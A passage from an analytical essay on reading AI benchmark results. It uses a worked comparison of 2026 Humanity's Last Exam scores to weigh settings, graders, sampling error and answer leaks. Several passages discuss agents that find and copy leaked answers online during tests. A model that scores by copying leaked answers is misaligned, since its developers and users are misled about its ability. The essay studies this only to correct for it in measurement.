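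The essay's main example is GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. This only weakly suggests that the score overstates ability outside the test, because companies can take years to adopt a tool that works.

The essay's own trials are more direct evidence. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were badly off. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still needed rewriting from scratch after about forty comments. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a publishing tool but made up the footnotes. Those systems are now about a year old, so the trials show more about the kinds of failure that benchmarks miss than about what current models can do.

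The main reply is that scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, so even an artificial test can track general progress. Ho and colleagues combined results from dozens of benchmarks into a single capability value for each model, and BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp rank models in a similar order although remembered facts help on only one of them. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which builds on the work of Ho and colleagues, notes that their capability values broadly match users' sense of which models are better. This would be surprising if HLE measured only a talent for exams.

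But a correlation across several years of models is a poor guide to the differences between the current leaders. Suppose two tests have a correlation *r* across all models, and the leaders' scores on one test vary only a fraction *u* as much as those of all models. If the relationship is linear with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation among the leaders is

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

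With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.25, the correlation falls to about 0.46. So an exam that reliably separates this year's models from those of 2024 may be little help to a buyer choosing between the two best. Epoch's work tasks fit this pattern. Open-weight models, which also trail on general benchmarks, struggled even with the well-defined tasks, but the index did not predict which of the leading models would do best.

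Scores also track progress better than they show what a model can do at a given moment. Epoch AI's February essay cites METR's finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A horizon of five hours on METR's main tasks could mean as little as three minutes on visual ones. Yet both horizons were doubling roughly twice a year. Someone who used the main tasks to judge computer use would have been about right about the trend but would have greatly overestimated what an agent could do at the time.

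Difficulty can have a similar effect within a single kind of task. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs in the video game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Top human players win an estimated 85% at the hardest difficulty.

Evidence from paid work supports the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of these projects than earlier models did. This is consistent with rising benchmark scores reflecting real progress, but it doesn't show that any particular benchmark predicts which projects a model can do.

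Tests based on real work also disagree on which model is best. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 206 tasks from fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite being weak at software engineering. In the same month, it finished 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Both results could be right, because the tests cover different work.

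Some work-based tests also have features of an exam. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from bankers, consultants and lawyers. About 90% of the tasks require a text response, and the developers used language models to make them harder, which may have left them less typical of the job.

A company choosing between two leading models would probably learn more by trying both on its own tasks and grading the results as it would grade an employee's work. It would need a fair number of tasks. If each model succeeds about half the time on 30 tasks, with one attempt each, their scores would have to differ by about 18 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, based on the earlier estimate for paired comparisons.

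## A worked reading of Humanity's Last Exam scores from autumn 2026

A reader who can't run a trial like that has to rely on published rankings. In one autumn 2026 ranking of HLE scores with tools, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, is first with 70.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.7% and Claude Opus 5 with 64.7%. Kimi's lead of 2.3 points amounts to about 58 of HLE's 2,500 questions.

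### Tracing the three scores

Moonshot measured the 70.0% itself and published it in a table when it launched the model in late October. LLM Reference copied the score and identifies the row as "HLE-Full w/ tools".

The 64.7% comes from Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5, but Anthropic's September table lists the model at 63.6%. The July score is an average of five trials, and the September one probably is too. If 13% of answers flip between runs, as on the coding tasks that Liu and Han reran, two such averages should rarely differ by more than about 0.6 points. Anthropic therefore probably changed a setting or tightened its check for leaked answers, so 63.6% is the better score to compare with newer Claude models.

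The 67.7% for Opus 5.5 is the hardest score to trace. It isn't among the 16 scores that LLM Reference lists, so readers should confirm it in Anthropic's system card of September 22 before repeating it. The score is at least plausible, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as on par with Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

The ranking is also incomplete. It omits Fable 5.1, whose score is higher than both of Opus 5's, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 74.2%, ahead of Kimi. Other lists have gaps too. On LLM Reference's list, the next score below Kimi's 70.0% is 63.9%, so someone who used only that list would think Kimi led by six points.

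### Checking the settings

The table compares what is known about Kimi's run with the settings Anthropic published for Opus 5. We assume Opus 5.5 was run with the same settings.

| Check | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | All 2,500 | All 2,500 |
| Attempts | Unconfirmed | Average of five |
| Effort | Maximum | Maximum |
| Tools | Unconfirmed | Web search, page fetching, code execution, tool calls from inside a program |
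| Token limit | Unconfirmed | 1 million, no compaction |
| Scaffold | Probably Claude Code | Not named |
| Blocklist and transcript review | Unconfirmed | Both |
| Grader | Unconfirmed | Claude Opus 4.6 |

**Question set and attempts.** The question sets match. Readers can't assume this with Moonshot's scores, because in 2025 the company compared Kimi K2 Thinking with rivals on the text-only questions. The number of attempts matters little, because even if Moonshot ran the test only once, that would add about half a point of noise to Kimi's score if answers flip at the rate assumed above.

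Both developers used the maximum effort setting. A mismatch could have changed the scores by far more than 2.3 points, since All Things How lists the older Claude Opus 4.7 at 43.0% on HLE with low effort, 55.4% with the second-highest setting and 54.7% with the highest. Customers who choose a cheaper setting can expect lower scores than those in the ranking.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says only, in a footnote, that the previous model, Kimi K3, had "general tools" on HLE. The quality of the search tool could easily affect the score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Luna. A higher token limit probably matters less, since Opus 5 gained about as much from tools with a limit of 1 million tokens as Claude Mythos Preview did with 3 million.

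**Scaffold.** *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter article about the launch, reports that Moonshot ran Kimi mostly in Claude Code. If that includes HLE, Moonshot used a scaffold built by Anthropic, its competitor. Even then, we couldn't conclude that the two runs were equivalent, because Anthropic describes the tools it gave Opus 5 but not the software that connected them.

**Leaked answers.** Anthropic blocked known sources of HLE answers in the search and page-fetching tools. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every transcript for leaked answers, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. Meta reports that it blocked four websites, including Hugging Face, for Muse Spark 1.1, which scored 62.1% with o3-mini as the grader. Neither LLM Reference nor Maier mentions a blocklist for Kimi's HLE run, though Maier reports that on OfficeQA, a test of financial analysis, Moonshot gave a score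 of zero to competitors' runs that looked up the reference answers online.

A blocklist can't help if a model saw the answers in training. Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, well over a year after HLE became public. LLM Reference's *HLE No Tools* quotes a warning about this from Scale AI, one of HLE's makers. Scale AI attached the warning to a score for OpenAI's o1-pro in April 2025, but it would apply to every model in the ranking.

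Graders can differ enough to affect this comparison. Suppose Kimi's true accuracy is 70%. A grader that accepts 98% of right answers would score it 2.1 points higher than one that accepts 95%, which is nearly the whole lead. Anthropic notes that on DRACO, a test of long research reports, changing the grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. HLE's short answers leave much less room for disagreement.

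### Adding up the errors

Kimi leads by 2.3 points, 70.0% to 67.7%. If the samples are independent, the margin of error on that gap is 2.6 points, so chance alone could explain the lead. If the two systems' results have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the margin falls to 1.8 points, and the lead would be statistically significant. Confirming that correlation would require the results for each question.

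In 2025, Perplexity's agents found leaked copies of HLE on 3.4% of the questions and gained about 0.7 points from them. If Kimi had no blocklist and found leaks at the same rate, a similar correction would reduce its lead from 2.3 points to 1.6. In the worst case at that rate, every leak turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a correction of 3.4 points would put Kimi 1.1 points behind. The correction could be larger if Kimi is a stronger search agent and found more copies.

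Anthropic's precautions could widen Kimi's apparent lead a little, since they can take away points a model would have earned anyway. Marking contaminated answers as wrong probably has little effect, because the three extra cases Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6's run lowered its score by only 0.1 points.

Differences in setup are harder to estimate, but a few models have HLE scores from two sources:

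- **Grok 4** scored 41.0% on the text-only questions according to xAI, but 38.6% when Moonshot tested it on the same questions. Both scores appear in Moonshot's notes for Kimi K2 Thinking, which FriendliAI, a hosting company, reproduces.
- **GPT-5** scored 35.2% on the full set according to OpenAI and 41.7% on the text-only questions in Moonshot's test. If the easier question set accounts for the usual two points, the setup accounts for about 4.5.
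- **Claude Fable 5** scored 63.9% with tools according to Anthropic, while Moonshot AI lists it at 63.0%. Without tools, the two companies' figures are 56.5% and 53.3%.

Moonshot's setup was worse for Grok 4 than xAI's and apparently better for GPT-5 than OpenAI's, so there is no consistent bias to correct for. The GPT-5 estimate is rough, because the text-only set raised Grok 4 Heavy's score by six points rather than two. But 4.5 points is a reasonable margin for two competent setups, and the 8 points suggested earlier for scaffolds with similar tools is a more cautious one.

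| Source of error | Effect on Kimi's 2.3-point lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | ±2.6 | Calculated from the scores, assuming independence |
| Leaked answers | −0.7, or −3.4 at worst | Measured on Perplexity's agents, assumed for Kimi |
| Tools, scaffold, limits and grader | ±4.5 | Estimated from older models, assumed for these two |
| The same, more cautiously | ±8 | Judgment |

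The question and setup errors combine to √(2.6² + 4.5²), or about 5.2 points. After the correction for leaks, Kimi leads by an estimated 1.6 points, give or take 5.2, so the true difference could be anywhere from 3.6 points in Opus 5.5's favor to 6.8 in Kimi's. With the cautious setup margin and the worst case for leaks, the range runs from 9.5 points in Opus 5.5's favor to 7.3 in Kimi's.

These ranges aren't formal confidence intervals, because their largest component is based on only three older models. Most of the uncertainty comes from the setup, so better statistics would hardly narrow the ranges. A paired comparison, for example, would only reduce the 5.2 to about 4.8. Running both models with the same tools and grader would narrow them much more.

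The same estimate supports firmer conclusions about some other pairs. Opus 5.5 leads Opus 5 by 3.0 points on the July score and by 4.1 on the September one. Both gaps are larger than the 2.6-point sampling margin, and the setup should matter much less if Anthropic used the same settings for both models. Kimi's 12.8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.2% in OpenAI's table, is too large for any of these errors to explain. Fable 5.2's lead over Kimi is 4.2 points, or 4.9 after correcting for leaks, just short of the 5.2-point margin.

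### The same models without tools

The order changes completely without tools. Artificial Analysis ran both models on HLE-Diamond without tools and measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 37% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The sampling margin on that 31-point gap is about 4 points, so chance can't explain it.

| Model | HLE with tools, developer's score | HLE-Diamond without tools | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
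| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 37% | −33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 68% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | 60% | −5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 64% | +7 |

The lack of tools may lower every model's score on HLE-Diamond, but the set is refined and probably has fewer wrong answer keys, which would raise scores. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on it without tools than on the original HLE with them. Kimi's 33-point drop is far outside the pattern for the other three models.

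No-tools scores on the original HLE would make a cleaner comparison, but they are harder to find. Opus 5 scored 56.3% without tools, while the highest score in LLM Reference's no-tools list is 49.8%, so the list is missing recent models. The best substitute for Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3, which scored 43.5% without tools and 56.0% with them. It made 22% fewer errors with tools, about the same reduction as for Claude models.

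Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more of the reinforcement learning that follows initial training. Such training could make a model considerably better at using tools, but it probably wouldn't add much factual knowledge. If K3.1 Pro would score 45% on HLE without tools, then tools removed 45% of its errors (25/55). Among the other models with published scores both with and without tools, the largest share was 30%, for DeepSeek's. If tools also removed 30% of Kimi's errors, its no-tools score would be 57%, slightly above Opus 5's. That is hard to reconcile with 37% on HLE-Diamond.

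A smaller version of this pattern appeared in 2025. Moonshot reported 44.9% with tools for Kimi K2 Thinking, ahead of GPT-5's 41.7%. Artificial Analysis tested both models without tools and found the opposite order, with GPT-5 at 26.5% and Kimi at 22.3%, according to *kimi k2 thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*.

### Why tools might help Kimi so much

Kimi may be very good at searching. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a model that could already make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help, and a model that recalls few obscure facts has more to gain from looking them up. Running code probably isn't the main reason for Kimi's advantage on HLE. On a 40-question physics test where every model could run code but had no internet access, Artificial Analysis measured 45% for Kimi and 61% for Opus 5.5. With so few questions, this is only weak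 evidence that the advantage comes from the web.

Leaked answers on the web are a second possible explanation, but they would have to be far more common than any study of HLE has found. If Kimi's no-tools score is 45% and tools legitimately remove 30% of its errors, it should reach 61.5%, leaving 8.5 points unexplained. If a leak raises its accuracy on a question from 61.5% to 95%, Kimi would have needed leaks on about 25% of the questions to gain those points. Agents have found leaked answers that often on medical exam questions, but studies of HLE have measured rates of 2% to 3.4%.

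Training contamination doesn't explain the pattern well. HLE-Diamond comes from the same public test, so memorized answers should have raised Kimi's score there too, except on questions whose answers the makers had since corrected.

The independent run may also have had a problem, such as replies hitting a length limit. An error in one test would not mean that Artificial Analysis underrates Kimi generally. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Artificial Analysis measured 67% for Kimi, the highest score of any model it tested and slightly above the 65.7% that Moonshot reported. This close match is also good evidence that Moonshot does not routinely exaggerate its results.

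Outsiders can now investigate, because Moonshot AI has posted the model's weights on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. A tester with enough hardware for its 2.8 trillion parameters could run it on the full HLE three times in the same scaffold: without tools, with tools and open web access, and with tools and Anthropic's blocklist. The first two runs would show how much tools add, and the third would show how much of that gain depends on the blocked websites. If the blocklist lowered the score, the tester could read the open-web transcripts for the questions the model no longer got right, to separate copied answers from useful research. The tester could also look for signs of copying by counting how often Kimi matches the wrong answers that *HLE-Verified* corrected.

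### What a careful writer could publish

The evidence supports these three sentences:

1. "Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 70.0% on the full Humanity's Last Exam with tools and maximum effort."
2. "If Claude Opus 5.5's reported 67.7% is correct, the two systems are too close to rank, because their developers tested them separately and not all of the settings are known."
3. "In Artificial Analysis's tests without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 was far ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on HLE-Diamond, by 68% to 37%."

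It doesn't support these:

1. "Kimi K3.1 Pro knows more than Claude Opus 5.5." The 70.0% measures a model with tools, and the independent no-tools result points strongly the other way.
2. "Leaked answers put Kimi K3.1 Pro in first place." Leaks could account for a lead of 2.3 points, but no one has shown that Kimi used any.
3. "Open-weight models have caught up with the best closed models on expert questions." The claim relies on one developer's score with tools, and Fable 5.2 has since scored higher.
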